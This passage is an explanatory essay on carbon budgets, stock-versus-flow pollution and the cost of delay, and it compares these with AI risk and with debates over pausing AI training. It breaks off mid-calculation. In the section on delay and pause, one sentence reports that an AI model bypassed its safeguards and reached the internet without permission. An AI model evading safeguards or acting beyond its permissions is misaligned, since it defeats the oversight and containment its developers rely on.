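# Carbon budgets, the cost of delay, and whether AI risk accumulates in the same way

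## Stocks, flows and what a year of waiting costs

A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping a given chance of holding global warming below a given level. Climate scientists have found that carbon dioxide warms the planet roughly in proportion to the total that people have ever emitted, so a year without cuts adds warming that lasts. A vague duty to emit less can therefore be expressed as a fixed total, and economists and courts now use such totals to argue about how soon governments must act.

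Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar question about timing. AI systems can do harm through accidents, through misuse and, some researchers fear, by escaping human control. Developers and critics disagree about how much each further year without stronger safeguards adds to the danger. If the danger builds up as carbon dioxide does, later caution cannot remove what each such year added, but if it fades once people act, a late start results only in the harm done in the meantime.

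A stock is an amount that has built up over time, such as the water in a bathtub, a national debt or the carbon dioxide in the air. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the litres a minute from the tap, the government's yearly deficit or the tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted per year. The decay rate is the share of a stock that disappears each year without further action.

People often mix up stocks and flows. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 students in a graduate course at MIT's business school a graph of people entering and leaving a department store over half an hour. Nearly all could tell when the most people entered (96%) and when the most left (95%), but only 44% could tell when the store was fullest, and only 31% when it was emptiest. A store fills as long as more people enter than leave, so this one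 was fullest at minute 13, where the two curves crossed. Yet 29% picked minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the widest margin. All the students had taken calculus, and in further experiments the mistake persisted with simpler graphs and more familiar settings.

People tend to expect a stock to move the way its flow moves, which Cronin and colleagues call the "correlation heuristic". But a government that halves its deficit still adds to its debt. Most adults in earlier experiments made the same error, believing that the amount of greenhouse gas in the air would level off while emissions still exceeded removal.

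### One equation and one late year

Next year's stock is this year's stock, less decay, plus this year's addition. With S for the stock, d for the decay rate and A for the addition:

S(next year) = (1 − d) × S(this year) + A(this year)

Newell and Pizer (2000) use this equation, with slightly different timing, to study pollution control in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*. (An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who cause it.) The decay rate d can take any value from 0 to 1. At d = 0 nothing ever disappears, a case Newell and Pizer call a "pure stock externality". At d = 1 each year's amount is gone by the next, so the stock is just the latest addition and the problem is one of flow.

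*Regulation Over Time*, a chapter of a course text in environmental economics, writes the same relation with a persistence rate, 1 − d, and expands it backwards year by year. Today's stock is then the latest addition, plus what survives of the addition before it, and so on back to the start. Each year's addition shrinks independently of the others, so we can follow the addition from one year of delay by itself.

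Suppose an activity adds 10 units a year to a stock, and people end it a year later than they could have. The delay adds 10 extra units, and the decay rate determines how many of them remain over time.

| Decay rate | Left after 1 year | Left after 10 years | Left after 50 years | Extra unit-years over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 500 |
| 10% a year | 9 | 3.5 | 0.05 | 99.5 |
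| Complete within the year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The middle row multiplies 10 by 0.9 for each year that passes. Half of the addition is gone in under seven years, and almost none is left after fifty. The last column counts one unit present for one year as one unit-year, which is a fair measure of harm if each unit does the same damage in every year it remains. By that measure, a year of delay adds harm in all three rows. With complete decay it adds 10 unit-years, all during that year. The decay rate applies only to the pollutant, so people injured in that year may stay injured after it is gone.

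Decay also changes what it takes to stop a stock from rising. Without decay, adding 10 units a year brings the stock to 500 after fifty years, and it keeps rising until the additions end. If 10% of the stock decays each year, the same additions bring it towards 100 units and no further, because at that level decay removes 10 units a year. Carbon dioxide is the leading example of a gas whose total emissions matter, and methane, which breaks down in the air within decades, is the leading example of one whose current emission rate matters.

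### Harm from the total, harm from the rate

Newell and Pizer give airborne soot and volatile organic compounds as examples of pollutants whose harm depends on the yearly flow of emissions. With greenhouse gases, hazardous waste, pesticides in groundwater and chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, the harm comes from a much larger stock that has built up over many years. Many activities do both kinds of damage. A lead smelter's fumes sicken its neighbours while the furnace runs, and its lead stays in the soil after the furnace has closed. *The Economics Of Stock Pollutants* (1995), an article for economics teachers, presents this mixture as the general case and the traditional textbook approach, which looks only at the flow, as a special case.

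The difference between stocks and flows also affects politics. Flow pollution tends to rise and then fall as a country gets richer, while stock pollution tends to keep rising. *The Environmental Kuznets Curve and Flow versus Stock Pollution* (Lieb, 2004) offers a possible explanation. In its model, a flow pollutant does its damage at once and a stock pollutant does it only in the future, so a succession of short-sighted governments cleans up the flow and lets the stock grow. This is a model result, and other explanations may fit the same pattern, but the incentive is easy to recognise, because the people who save money by delaying cuts to a stock pollutant are mostly not the people harmed by the delay.

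A permanent addition to a stock can still be small. If the stock in the worked example already stands at 1,000 units when the late year begins, the extra 10 units raise it by 1%, and they are still a small part of the problem fifty years later. If harm is proportional to the amount present, 1,000 units that last one year do as much damage as 10 permanent units do in a century. So to judge how serious an addition is, we need to know its size and how much harm each unit does, as well as whether it is irreversible.

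Newell and Pizer generalize the point about size. When the existing stock is large compared with a single year's addition, either each unit avoided this year is worth about as much as the next, because no single year changes the total much, or every unit is so harmful that people should stop almost all of the activity at once. This year's exact amount is therefore unlikely to be critical. Their result weakens when the stock is less than about twenty times the yearly flow.

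Repeated delay still adds up. Anyone who argues that one more year adds only 1% can make the same argument next year, and fifty such years add 500 units.

### Delay and pause

So far, waiting has meant delay in the usual climate-policy sense, where people put off cuts or safeguards while the harmful activity continues. In a pause, people instead stop the activity itself for a time. In the worked example, a year's delay adds 10 units, and a year's pause keeps 10 units out, at least for as long as nobody works faster afterwards to catch up.

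The AI debate often uses "delay" and "pause" interchangeably. At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had "delayed" the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a shift of at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a large language model.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quoted the passage but used "paused" in its title. *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (UNN, 2026), a Ukrainian news agency's report, used "pause" and "postponed" in its headline and "delay" in its text. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) used "delayed" for both Anthropic and OpenAI, which had held up training of its most powerful models in September after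 one of them bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

Anthropic's step was a pause in the strict sense, since the company stopped doing something it would otherwise have done, but it was a narrow one. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research runs inside the company continued and were expected to make up part of the lost time. Other developers could still carry on as before.

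*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the step, also calls "stopping or pausing AI development" both "infeasible and undesirable". The two positions are consistent because Amodei is rejecting a halt to the whole field, while his company halted only one training run. The word "pause" is therefore of little use without details of who stops, what they stop and for how long. Anthropic had made the same distinction in June, when Quartz (2026) reported its view that a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. It argued that a single company stopping alone would mostly change who was in the lead.

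A third word, pacing, falls in between. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses it to mean moderating when developers in a given country, or in the world, build AI systems above a stated level of capability. Pacing lowers the yearly addition to the stock without necessarily bringing it to zero, so it is closer to a cut in emissions than to a halt.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people should wait before launching a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, while safety research lowers the chance of disaster. He calls this waiting "optimal delay". It is a form of restraint, whereas delay in climate policy is a lack of restraint, so "the cost of delay" has opposite meanings in the two literatures.

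Bostrom argues that waiting also does harm, because about 170,000 people die every day and he expects a successful superintelligence to prevent most such deaths. His simplest model compares a remaining life of 40 years without superintelligence to one of 1,400 years with it. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. Once he lets safety improve with time, the best wait is usually a few years at most, though it grows when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. The 97% figure depends on the 1,400-year estimate and on Bostrom's stated choice to count only the interests of people already alive. A reader who gives weight to future generations has no reason to accept that threshold. But those objections don't change his underlying point that a pause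 prevents some harm and lets other harm continue, and that both should be counted.

### Four questions for any case

The equation suggests four questions, which apply to a gas, a published AI model or a stockpile of computer chips alike.

1. Does harm follow the total or the current rate? Where it follows the total, ending the activity stops the harm from growing but leaves the existing harm in place. Where it follows the rate, the harm ends, or soon fades, when the activity does.

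2. Do additions sum? A tonne of carbon dioxide from one country and a tonne from another make two tonnes, and the air does not distinguish between them. Knowledge behaves differently. If two people publish the same secret, the second publication adds little to what the world knows. A fixed budget makes sense only where additions sum, because otherwise there is no total to share out.

3. Does the total fade, or can anyone remove it? Decay is the drain in the bathtub, and removal is somebody with a bucket. Even a stock with no decay is reversible if people can take units out at a bearable cost, and in the worked example the removal of 10 units would cancel the late year from then on. The harm done before the removal would still have happened.

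4. What makes it grow while people wait? The example has a constant 10 units a year, and real activities seldom hold so steady. If the yearly addition is rising, next year's delay costs more than this year's. A stock can also feed itself, as a debt does when the borrower leaves the interest unpaid. And the additions may come from people whom the person waiting does not control: if ten equal sources supply the 10 units and one of them pauses, 9 units a year still arrive.

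## Carbon dioxide: why warming follows the running total

Climate scientists used to set many of their targets as concentrations. For example, a study would look for ways to reach 450 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide in the air in 2100, taking that as the level that keeps warming below 2 °C. *Evaluating multiple emission pathways for fixed cumulative carbon dioxide emissions* describes this practice and the later move to targets for total emissions. The weakness of a concentration target is that temperature lags behind concentration, because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm and draws heat away from the surface until it does. If carbon dioxide held steady at 450 ppm, the planet would therefore go on warming for a long time, towards a final temperature that scientists could estimate only roughly.

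A total avoids much of this difficulty. If people emit a given amount and then stop, the temperature soon afterwards is close to the long-run temperature. *Cumulative carbon as a policy framework for achieving climate stabilization* (Matthews, Solomon and Pierrehumbert, 2012) lists this among the advantages of thinking in totals. The idea is older than most of the evidence for it. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), in a question-and-answer sheet on a 2009 paper, "The Carbon Logic" had set a limit of 225 billion tonnes of carbon more than a decade earlier. In 2009, researchers published several papers testing how well a total predicts peak warming.

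Some of these papers report emissions in tonnes of carbon and others in tonnes of carbon dioxide. One tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. GtCO2 stands for a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

### The papers of 2009

Myles Allen, a physicist at Oxford, and his colleagues ran a broad range of emission pathways through simple models of the climate and the carbon cycle, which they had fitted to observations and to the results of larger models. They found that peak warming depended on the total emitted and hardly at all on the timing or peak rate of emissions. A trillion tonnes of carbon, or 3,670 GtCO2, produced a most likely peak warming of 2 °C from carbon dioxide alone, with a 5–95% range of 1.3 to 3.9 °C. People had already emitted about half of that trillion by 2009.

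Meinshausen and colleagues (2009), in *Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2 °C*, estimated the chance that a given emissions total would take the world past 2 °C before 2100. They used a small, fast model that imitates larger climate models, and varied 82 of its parameters. They compared more than three million parameter combinations with surface temperatures since 1850, ocean heat since 1961, and estimates of how much heat each pollutant was trapping or reflecting in 2005. Then they ran nearly 1,000 emission pathways, each with 600 parameter sets constrained by this comparison. They took the share of a pathway's runs that went above 2 °C as its chance of doing so.

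| Carbon dioxide emitted, 2000–49 | Chance of passing 2 °C, main case | Range across published estimates of climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 886 GtCO2 | 20% | 8–37% |
| 1,000 GtCO2 | 25% | 10–42% |
| 1,158 GtCO2 | 33% | 16–51% |
| 1,437 GtCO2 | 50% | 29–70% |

The range in the last column is so wide because scientists disagree about climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. A government that accepts a one-in-two chance of passing 2 °C can allow 551 GtCO2 more than one that accepts a one-in-five chance, a difference of about fifteen years of emissions at the rate of the time. Stating a budget therefore requires choosing an acceptable chance of passing 2 °C, and *The risk of climate ruin* criticises governments for never making clear what chance they would accept.

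Meinshausen and colleagues also estimated that all proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would emit about 2,800 GtCO2 if burned, nearly three times the budget that kept the risk to one in four.

The result from Meinshausen and colleagues is slightly weaker evidence than Allen's that totals matter more than rates. Pathways with the same emissions in 2020 led to very different peak warming, but emissions in 2050 predicted peak warming about as well as the total did. The pathways were smooth, and in the low ones the heating effect peaked around 2050, so a pathway with low emissions in that year usually had a low total too. For an even chance of limiting warming to 2 °C, Meinshausen and colleagues allowed 1,437 GtCO2 between 2000 and 2049, while emissions in Allen's idealized pathways were 1,550 to 1,950 GtCO2. Much of the gap is presumably because Allen counted only carbon dioxide, while Meinshausen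 and colleagues included methane and other pollutants.

Matthews, Gillett and colleagues (2009), in *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions*, started from three findings of earlier modelling experiments. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming however much is already in the air. The total that people can emit if the climate is to stabilize doesn't depend on when they emit it. And the warming from a single burst of emissions stays about constant for decades to centuries. If every tonne adds the same amount of warming and that amount stays, then warming is simply a constant multiplied by the total:

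warming = k × (all carbon dioxide emitted so far)

The constant k is the slope of a straight line, and a good deal of later work on carbon budgets is about its size.

Zickfeld, Eby and colleagues (2009), in *Setting cumulative emissions targets to reduce the risk of dangerous climate change*, worked in the opposite direction, starting from a temperature target and estimating the probability that a given level of emissions would push warming past it. Their estimates allowed for uncertainty in climate sensitivity and in how the carbon cycle responds to warming. Zickfeld had presented the approach, with results from the University of Victoria's climate model, in a 2008 workshop talk called *Emission pathways reducing the risk of dangerous climate change*.

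*Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions* (Solomon, Plattner and colleagues, 2009) found that climate change from rising carbon dioxide is largely irreversible for 1,000 years after emissions stop. NOAA (2009), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, where Susan Solomon worked, said in its announcement that this held for surface temperature, rainfall and sea level.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, featured the running total prominently in its 2013 report. In *Changing climate change*, Lahn (2020) found through interviews that the scientists who wrote the relevant chapter had wanted something new to report, and that some of them had worked on the studies that calculated budgets for 2 °C. This helps explain why the idea spread so fast, but it doesn't affect whether the physics is right.

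### Why a late tonne warms about as much as an early one

Carbon dioxide traps less extra heat per tonne as more of it builds up. The gas absorbs heat most strongly at certain wavelengths, and at the strongest of these the air already blocks nearly all it can, so additional gas works mainly at the edges. The effect follows a logarithm. Liddicoat, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Role of Earth system processes in the relationship between climate change*, use this formula for the UK Earth System Model, a large computer model of the climate together with its plants, soils and oceans:

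extra heat trapped = 5.34 × ln(C ÷ C₀) watts per square metre

Here C is the concentration of carbon dioxide and C₀ is its level in 1850. Near 280 ppm, roughly the pre-industrial level, one more ppm traps an extra 0.019 watts per square metre. At 425.6 ppm, the 2025 average in Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, one more ppm traps 0.0125. At 560 ppm it would trap 0.0095, half as much as at 280 ppm.

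If that were the only effect, each tonne would warm the planet less than the one before. But as emissions accumulate, plants, soils and the sea tend to absorb a smaller share of each tonne, so more of it stays in the air. Seawater takes up carbon dioxide through a reaction that uses up carbonate, and with less carbonate it can absorb less of the next tonne. Extra carbon dioxide makes plants grow faster, but in many places a shortage of nitrogen limits that growth. A later tonne therefore tends to add more ppm than an earlier one, but each of those ppm traps less heat.

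Over many centuries, the logarithmic effect of carbon dioxide on temperature and the chemistry of seawater together offer an explanation of why warming rises in a straight line with total emissions. Over decades, which matter more for policy, the reason is still in dispute. One account is that the same mixing of ocean water carries both heat and carbon downwards, so the two keep pace. *Warming proportional to cumulative carbon emissions not explained by heat and carbon sharing mixing processes* (2023) rejects that account. Climate models still consistently produce the proportionality, but because scientists can only partly explain it, they have less reason to trust it outside the range they have tested.

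*The oceanic origin of path-independent carbon budgets* (2017) isolates the carbon cycle's contribution by running the University of Victoria model with and without the cycle's response to rising carbon dioxide. The gas warmed the planet in both cases. With the response, the budget for 2 °C changed by only 0.3% when carbon dioxide rose by 5 ppm a year instead of 2 ppm. Without it, the budget at the faster rate was 17% larger, probably because a fast rise gives the ocean less time to warm, so surface warming lags further behind and more carbon can be emitted before it reaches 2 °C. In the normal model, a fast rise also gives the sea and plants less time to absorb carbon, so more stays in the air, which cancels the increase in the budget.

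### What happens when emissions stop

After emissions end, the ocean keeps absorbing carbon dioxide, so the concentration in the air falls and the air traps less heat, which cools the surface. Meanwhile, the deep ocean warms and draws less heat from the surface, which warms the surface. Solomon and colleagues found that these two effects largely cancel, so air temperatures do not drop significantly for at least 1,000 years.

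The sums are easy to follow with a relation that Liddicoat and colleagues use:

warming ≈ (extra heat trapped − heat going into the ocean) ÷ λ

λ (lambda) measures how strongly the planet sheds heat to space as it warms. In the standard version of their model, λ is 0.735 watts per square metre for each degree, and the planet is 2.7 °C warmer when carbon dioxide has doubled. The logarithmic formula gives 3.7 watts per square metre of trapped heat at that point. For the relation to hold, about 1.7 of those watts must go into the ocean, leaving 2.0 to warm the surface.

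If people then kept the concentration at its doubled level, which would require continued emissions, the ocean would slowly warm until it stopped taking up heat. By then, all 3.7 watts would go towards warming the surface, and the temperature would approach 5 °C above its starting level.

Now suppose they stopped emitting instead. The ocean's uptake of heat would still fall from 1.7 watts towards zero, but the trapped heat would fall too. If the trapped heat eventually fell to 2.0 watts, the surface would be as warm as on the day emissions stopped. By the logarithmic formula, the trapped heat reaches 2.0 watts when the concentration has fallen from twice its 1850 level to a little over 1.4 times that level. More than half of the extra gas would have left the air without any reduction in warming. This calculation is simplified because it uses a single λ, but it shows how a gas and the harm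 it does can decay at different rates.

The zero emissions commitment is the warming or cooling that occurs after carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero, when people remove as much as they emit. Theory and models put it near zero. According to *A committed fourfold increase in ocean oxygen loss* (2021), these predict that surface temperature would essentially stop rising and stay fairly stable for many decades to centuries.

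However, no law of physics makes the cooling and the warming cancel exactly. If the imbalance caused even 0.1 °C of further warming, then at a middling estimate of 0.45 °C per 1,000 GtCO2, people would have to emit about 220 GtCO2 less to end up at the same temperature. That is roughly five years of emissions at the 2024 rate.

Even after the surface temperature stabilized, the deep sea would go on losing oxygen for a long time, and sea levels would keep rising as ice melted and the deep water warmed.

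### How steep the line is

The slope k is called the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE), the warming per 1,000 GtCO2 emitted. Modellers measure it in a standard experiment. They raise the CO2 concentration by 1% a year until it doubles, which takes 70 years, work out how much carbon people would have had to emit to cause that rise, and divide the warming by those emissions. The UK model warms by 2.67 °C for 1,077 billion tonnes of carbon, so its TCRE is 2.48 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, or 0.68 °C per 1,000 GtCO2.

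That is a high value. *Evaluating multiple emission pathways* cites the range in the IPCC's 2013 report, 0.8 to 2.5 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, which equals 0.22 to 0.68 °C per 1,000 GtCO2, with a midpoint of 0.45. The top of the range is about three times the bottom, so scientists are much surer that the relation is a straight line than of its slope.

To test where some of this uncertainty comes from, Liddicoat and colleagues changed one natural process at a time in a single climate model and reran the standard experiment after each change. When eleven models give eleven slopes, it is hard to tell which process is responsible, because the models differ in the natural processes they include.

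| Process | Change in TCRE when the model includes it |
|---|---|
| Fire that burns vegetation and soil carbon | +14.6% |
| Shortage of nitrogen, which limits plant growth | +9.7% |
| Scattered sunlight, calculated from local cloud and haze | +8.5% |
| Methane from wetlands that responds to the climate | +5.1% |
| Vegetation that shifts as the climate changes | −1.5% |
| Gases from plants that form haze | −1.4% |

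Nitrogen shortage raises the slope almost entirely through the carbon cycle. Plants absorb less, so the share of emissions still in the air when atmospheric carbon dioxide has doubled rises from 51.5% to 56.4%. Wetland methane leaves that share unchanged and raises the slope only by adding warming.

With all six processes switched on, TCRE reached 0.85 °C per 1,000 GtCO2. That is a poor forecast for the real planet, because an earlier version of the UK model had the steepest slope of the eleven in the last international comparison, where slopes ranged from about 0.36 to 0.63 °C. The percentages are more useful than the absolute figure. Other modelling groups are now adding fire, nitrogen and wetland methane, and Liddicoat and colleagues expect this to raise the average slope, which would shrink carbon budgets. They think the new figures are unlikely to appear before 2028. The relation stayed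 close to a straight line in all their runs, so their experiment casts doubt on the size of the slope but not on the proportionality.

### Where the line stops being straight

The IPCC's 2013 range applies only until cumulative emissions reach about 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon (7,300 GtCO2) or temperatures peak. People have emitted roughly a third of that total. Above it, the weakening sinks cannot easily keep offsetting the logarithmic effect. Each additional ppm of CO2 continues to trap less heat than the one before, but the share of each tonne that stays in the air cannot exceed 100% unless warming makes the land release carbon.

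Permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year, holds the remains of old plants, which rot and give off carbon dioxide and methane when the ground thaws. The amount depends on how warm the ground gets and for how long, so total human emissions alone do not determine it. Models are only beginning to include this loss, and Liddicoat and colleagues think it could weaken the land's uptake of carbon considerably. The IPCC corrects its carbon budgets for missing processes, but Liddicoat and colleagues object that this fits badly with a set of models in which some already include a process and others leave it out.

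*Assessing "Dangerous Climate Change"* (Hansen et al., 2013) disagrees more fundamentally with the 2009 papers. It accepts that people associate a trillion tonnes of carbon with 2 °C, but argues that this total would set off slow feedbacks and eventually bring 3–4 °C of warming. Shrinking ice sheets, for example, expose darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. The paper proposes a limit of about 500 billion tonnes from fossil fuels, with another 100 billion tonnes stored in plants and soils. The dispute is largely about how far ahead to look. The straight line describes warming over decades and a few centuries, and may be right for that period even though it leaves out later changes in ice sheets. Anyone who cares about the more distant future has reason to want a smaller total.

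Proportionality is also less certain when the running total of emissions falls. In an overshoot, warming exceeds a target and people then bring it back down by removing more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. The climate may not retrace its path, and *General circulation and global heat transport in a quadrupling CO2 pulse experiment* gives two causes. Part of the climate system may have passed a threshold, or it may respond more slowly than the concentration changes. The Southern Ocean, for instance, has stored a great deal of heat and releases it slowly.

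Even where the temperature does come down, some of the damage remains. Schleussner and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, estimated that each 100 years above 1.5 °C adds about 40 cm to sea-level rise by 2300, on top of about 80 cm without overshoot. They found no reason to expect quick recovery in the deep ocean, species' range and abundance, or crop yields.

### Carbon dioxide and the four questions

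The harm from carbon dioxide depends on both the total emitted, which determines peak warming, and the yearly rate, which determines how fast the warming happens. Cutting emissions slows the warming at once, which helps farmers and forests that have to adapt, but temperatures keep rising until net emissions reach zero.

The warming effects of carbon dioxide emissions add up almost perfectly across decades and countries. A tonne from a power station in 1950 and a tonne from a burning forest in 2030 cause about the same warming, at least while total emissions stay within the range where warming rises linearly with them.

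Some of the carbon dioxide people emit leaves the air over the following centuries, but the warming it causes hardly fades for 1,000 years. In this literature, "irreversible" means irreversible without deliberate removal. People can lower the temperature again by taking carbon dioxide out of the air, either by growing forests or with machines, but the sea-level rise caused by a century of extra warmth would remain.

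The total grows as long as anyone emits. Forster and colleagues estimate that 2024 emissions were 38.6 GtCO2 from fossil fuels and industry and 4.6 GtCO2 from changes in land use. They put human-caused warming at 1.37 °C in 2025. They see evidence that the growth of carbon dioxide emissions is slowing, but as long as emissions grow at all, each year adds more to the total than the year before. Thawing permafrost could also add carbon that no government has budgeted for.

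## The carbon budget for 1.5 °C: how it is calculated and what delay does to it

If warming rises in a straight line with the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, a limit on warming is also a limit on emissions. Scientists calculate the remaining budget by dividing the warming left before the limit by the warming per tonne of carbon dioxide. They usually do this for 1.5 °C and 2 °C, because governments agreed in the 2015 Paris Agreement to hold warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. The calculation is simple, but its inputs change every year, sometimes by enough to mask the effect of a whole year of emissions on the budget.

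### From a temperature to a number of tonnes

Forster and colleagues update the IPCC's main climate figures every year, using the IPCC's own methods. In June 2026 they calculated the budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C like this:

1. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24 °C over 2016–2025, which leaves 0.26 °C.
2. Pollutants other than carbon dioxide will add about 0.10 °C, which leaves 0.16 °C for carbon dioxide.
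3. At a TCRE of 0.45 °C per 1,000 GtCO2, that 0.16 °C corresponds to about 360 GtCO2.
4. The 1.24 °C is a ten-year average, so the count starts in the middle of the decade, around the beginning of 2021. From then to the end of 2025 people emitted 213 GtCO2. Thawing permafrost and similar feedbacks take up another 7.

This leaves about 140 GtCO2, yet Forster and colleagues give 130, counted from the start of 2026. Rounding is enough to explain the difference, because they publish the first two inputs only to the nearest hundredth of a degree, and at this slope each hundredth corresponds to 22 GtCO2. The 0.16 °C could therefore be between 0.15 and 0.17 °C, and the budget between about 110 and 160 GtCO2, so we can infer little from a change of 10 GtCO2.

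The IPCC's method also includes the zero emissions commitment, which is the further warming or cooling expected after CO2 emissions reach net zero. Its central estimate is about zero, so it doesn't change the sum, but its uncertainty affects the odds of staying within 1.5 °C.

Human-caused warming had reached 1.37 °C in 2025, which left 0.13 °C before 1.5 °C. Carbon dioxide alone would cause that much warming after about 290 GtCO2 of emissions, but the budget is smaller because other pollutants will use up about half of the gap. Between the middle of the decade and 2025, warming rose by 0.13 °C, and the 213 GtCO2 emitted in that time account for roughly 0.10 °C of the rise. Other pollutants had therefore contributed about 0.03 °C of their expected 0.10 °C, with 0.07 °C to come. That leaves 0.06 °C for carbon dioxide, or a little over 130 GtCO2.

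The allowance for other pollutants depends on what governments do about them. Forster and colleagues assume that between 2020 and 2050 methane emissions fall by about 50%, nitrous oxide by about 20% and sulphur dioxide by about 80%. Cutting methane and nitrous oxide reduces warming, but cutting sulphur dioxide adds to it, because sulphur dioxide forms a haze that reflects sunlight. Depending on how well those cuts go, the carbon dioxide budget could be about 200 GtCO2 larger or smaller than the central estimate of 130 GtCO2. That means as much as 330 GtCO2 could remain, or the budget could already have been exceeded by 70 GtCO2.

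An even chance is also a low standard. For an 83% chance of staying below 1.5 °C, Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives 30 GtCO2 from the start of 2026, which the world emitted in about eight months. Even these odds are too optimistic, because they account only for uncertainty in TCRE. When Forster and colleagues add uncertainty about warming after net zero, other pollutants and missing feedbacks, some of the budgets for low warming limits and high chances of staying below them become negative. A negative budget means that even stopping emissions today would not give that chance of staying below the limit.

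### Why the estimate moves, and why it sometimes stands still

The budget for 1.5 °C has shrunk much faster than emissions alone explain. The IPCC's 2021 report estimated it at 500 GtCO2 from the start of 2020. By June 2026, Forster and colleagues had estimated it at 130 GtCO2 from the start of 2026. Emissions over those six years account for only about 250 of the 370 GtCO2 difference.

Most of the other 120 GtCO2 or so came from a revised estimate of the effect of haze. Newer models estimate that haze cools the planet more, and so that cleaning it up will reveal more warming, which took about 100 GtCO2 off the budget. A newer set of emission scenarios took off about 10, and warmer recent years than expected took off a few tens more. (These figures are rounded and add up to slightly more than 370.) About a third of the fall therefore came from revised science.

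Revisions can also raise the estimated budget. The 2025 edition of the same yearly update put it at 130 GtCO2 from the start of 2025, according to *Global carbon emissions on track to exhaust 1.5°C budget in three years*, a news report from that June. People emitted about 42 GtCO2 during 2025, yet the next edition gave 130 again.

Other researchers publish a second series of estimates each November. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) lists their 2025 figure as 170 GtCO2, and the Global Carbon Project announced a figure of 150 GtCO2 in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*.

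| Estimate | Counted from the start of | GtCO2 left for an even chance of 1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2021 | 2020 | 500 |
| Forster and colleagues, June 2025 | 2025 | 130 |
| Global Carbon Project, November 2025 | 2026 | 170 |
| Forster and colleagues, June 2026 | 2026 | 130 |
| Global Carbon Project, November 2026 | 2027 | 150 |

The budget estimate did not change in 2025 because scientists lowered their figure for past warming. According to Climate Change Tracker, human-caused warming rose by less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. Forster and colleagues trace part of the change to a new version of one of the main temperature records, which slightly reduced estimated warming for past years as well. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 GtCO2, a year's emissions correspond to 0.019 °C, so lowering the warming estimate by 0.02 °C is enough to offset a year of emissions in the budget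 calculation.

The emissions of 2025 still used up part of the budget, but an upward revision of about the same size left the estimate almost unchanged. Without those emissions, the estimate of June 2026 would have been about 170 GtCO2.

The November series fell by only 20 GtCO2 in a year when people emitted 43.3, which may be because it averages two older estimates. Both of its figures match the average of the IPCC's 2021 estimate and the latest from Forster and colleagues, each reduced by emissions since its start date. For November 2025, these are 500 less 250 and 130 less 42, which average 169. For November 2026, they are 500 less 293 and 130 less 43, which average 147. The match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the IPCC half of the average fell by a full year's emissions while the Forster half barely changed, and the 20 GtCO2 difference between the two series reflects how much weight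 each gives to a report from 2021.

Estimates of past emissions change as well. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the latest edition puts historical fossil emissions about 0.3 GtCO2 a year higher than the previous one did, mainly because new research found that ageing cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than previously thought. This adds about 2 GtCO2 to the total since 2020, which is too little to show after rounding.

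Disagreement about what counts as an emission has a much larger effect. For 2023, countries' greenhouse gas reports add up to 10.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent less than the estimate that Forster and colleagues use, and most of the gap concerns forests. Trees grow faster in air with more carbon dioxide. Governments count that extra growth as a removal if it happens on land they manage, while the scientific accounts treat it as part of the natural sink. TCRE already includes the natural sink, because it measures warming after plants and the sea have absorbed some of the carbon dioxide emitted. A government that subtracts the extra growth from its emissions and then compares the result with a carbon budget therefore counts that growth twice. If every government did this, the world could report net zero well before it reached the net zero that the budget depends on.

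### What a year of delay does

Carbon Brief expects emissions of 43.3 GtCO2 in 2026, the highest ever, up from 42.8 in 2025. Fossil emissions probably fell by 0.4%, largely because the conflict in Iran and the closure of the strait of Hormuz cut oil use. But emissions from peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia, in a year with a strong El Niño, more than offset the fall. Total emissions have grown by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before, so we can treat them as flat until cuts begin in a simple calculation of delay.

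For an even chance of staying below 2 °C, the November 2026 estimate leaves 1,035 GtCO2 from the start of 2027. Suppose that people cut emissions by the same number of tonnes each year, so that a graph of emissions falls in a straight line to zero. The area under the line is a triangle, and it must equal the budget:

½ × yearly emissions × years to zero = budget

The line can therefore last for twice the budget divided by yearly emissions, or about 48 years. A year of flat emissions uses up 43.3 GtCO2, which shortens the line by two years because of the factor of two. Since the cuts also start a year later, emissions must reach zero only one year earlier.

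People could instead cut by the same percentage every year. Emissions would then never quite reach zero, but they would add up to a finite total, namely yearly emissions divided by the rate of cutting. Setting that total equal to the budget gives

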